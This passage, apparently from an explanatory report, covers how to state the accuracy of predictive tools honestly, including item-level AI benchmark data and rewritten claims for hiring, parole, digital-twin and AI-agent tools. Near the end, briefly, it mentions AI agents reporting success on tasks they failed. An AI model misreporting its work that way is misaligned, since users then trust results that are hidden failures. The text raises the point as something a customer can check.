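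AI benchmarks could publish more detailed data than clinical studies, because test questions raise no medical privacy concerns. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that developers publish the content of each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

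Results for each question show things that an average hides. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and tested 32 combinations of model and benchmark. In the typical combination, scores on single questions changed by nearly seven percentage points on average, but gains and losses cancelled out, so the average score changed by less than one point. A customer with detailed results could also calculate the success rate on the questions most like their own work.

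Publishing the questions would let developers train new models on them, which would spoil the benchmark. Reynolds suggests giving independent auditors or other researchers controlled access instead. Developers should also release the results of repeated runs.

### What a full statement contains

These rules and the evidence in earlier sections suggest that a complete claim should cover six points:

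1. What the tool predicts or does, for which cases, and how the researchers measured the result. "Job performance" might mean a supervisor's rating after one year, for warehouse workers hired in 2025.
2. How much better the tool does than an uninformed baseline. If it would replace an existing method, the comparison should include that method as well.
3. The likely error for one case. For a quantity, this is a prediction interval. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is a probability, along with how precisely researchers know the rate in the group it comes from.
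4. The number of false alarms and misses, at the threshold and base rate that apply where people will use the tool.
5. How often repeated runs, or other models that are about as good, give the same answer for the same case.
6. What nobody has tested, such as other groups of people, later versions of the software or less favourable conditions.

Some claims don't need all six. A company that only ranks applicants, for example, has no fixed threshold to report, but it should still say how many of the people it rejects would have done well.

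When a claim leaves out something important, a reader can fall back on a weaker version of it. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) did this systematically in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of language models. If a study didn't report details such as the benchmark version or the number of attempts, they kept only a narrower claim, without the numbers.

### Four claims rewritten

The figures in these examples come from earlier sections, and the details about who was tested are invented.

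A recruiter with a hiring test that correlates .30 with performance might write to an applicant who scored one standard deviation below the mean:

> Our test predicts job performance, and your score shows that you are unlikely to do well here.

A better version would be:

> About 38 of every 100 applicants with your score perform above average after a year in this job, compared with 50 of every 100 applicants overall. Average performance is 100 points. We expect about 95 points from you, but 95% of people with your score end up somewhere between 67 and 124. We have not checked whether the test works equally well for people who have already done this job elsewhere.

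These numbers are based on the assumption that scores and performance follow a bell curve. A company with enough records should count how many people with similar scores did well, and use that count instead.

Suppose a parole board's risk tool has an AUC of .70. A psychologist might report:

> The tool is 70% accurate, and it has identified this prisoner as high-risk.

An AUC of .70 doesn't mean that 70% of the tool's classifications are right. With a base rate of 10% and a specificity of 80%, about 77% are right, while calling everybody harmless would be right 90% of the time. The board needs different numbers:

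> This prisoner's score is above our threshold. Of 1,000 men released in this state, the tool flagged 226. Of those, 46 (20%) committed a violent offence within two years, compared with 10% of all the men released. The tool did not flag the other 54 men who committed one. Given the size of the sample, the rate among flagged men is probably between 16% and 26%. We have not tested the tool on women or on men released since 2024.

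The psychologist should add whether the prisoner also scores above the threshold on another reasonable tool. If he doesn't, the board has a reason to look more closely at his case.

A company that sells digital twins might advertise:

> Our twins predict your customers' answers with 75% accuracy.

The twins in the Columbia study reached this figure on a measure of closeness. A company with the same results should write:

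> On a seven-point scale, our twins' answers differ from the real person's by 1.5 points on average. The same model without any information about the person is off by 1.6 points. The twins are slightly better at telling people apart, with an average correlation of .20 between predicted and actual answers to a question. We have not tested whether they predict what people buy.

If the 75% were instead relative to people's own consistency, the company would have to say so and give the baseline, which was also 75% on the General Social Survey.

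Finally, the seller of an AI agent with a two-hour time horizon might promise:

> The agent can do any task that takes a person up to two hours.

With results like those of GPT-5, the seller could say:

> On software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, the agent succeeds about half the time. We ran it several times on each task that takes a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. It completed about a third of these tasks on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. All the tasks had clear instructions and results that a program could check. We have not tested the agent on your code.

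The customer should also ask how often the agent reports success on a task it has failed, since a hidden failure can do more harm than an obvious one. If the customer has a few dozen typical tasks of their own, trying the agent on those will probably be more informative than the time horizon.

### Whether careful wording undersells useful tools

Tools described in sentences like these are often useful, even though the sentences may make them sound worthless. The hiring test gives very little information about one applicant, but it can still raise the number of successful trainees from 60 to 92 out of 200.

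Each reader should get the figures for their own decision, so the head of personnel should hear about the 92 trainees and the applicant about her 38% chance.

A fair account of a tool's errors should also include how well people do without the tool, if anyone has measured that. Otherwise, a judge who learns that 80% of flagged prisoners don't reoffend may decide to trust her own impression, although the studies that compared tools with unaided judgement favour the tools. Sometimes a tool is nearly useless, and an honest description will make it look that way. An example is using a polygraph to find ten spies among thousands of loyal employees.

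A busy judge may read only the first line of a long statement, so the figure that matters most for the decision should come first. Methods and untested conditions can follow, as long as they are in the same document.

In the experiments by Zhang, Heck and colleagues mentioned earlier, people interpreted results much more accurately when they saw the precision of the average and the spread of individual outcomes side by side. This supports giving an applicant the range of 67 to 124 as well as the expected 95. But numbers alone may not always help. Weber and colleagues present evidence of judges who overestimate risk even when they know the rates.

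Developers can test their wording before publishing. They could show the parole statement to 20 people who haven't seen the data and ask how many of 100 flagged prisoners will commit a violent offence. If many answer 70 when the correct answer is 20, the statement needs rewriting.
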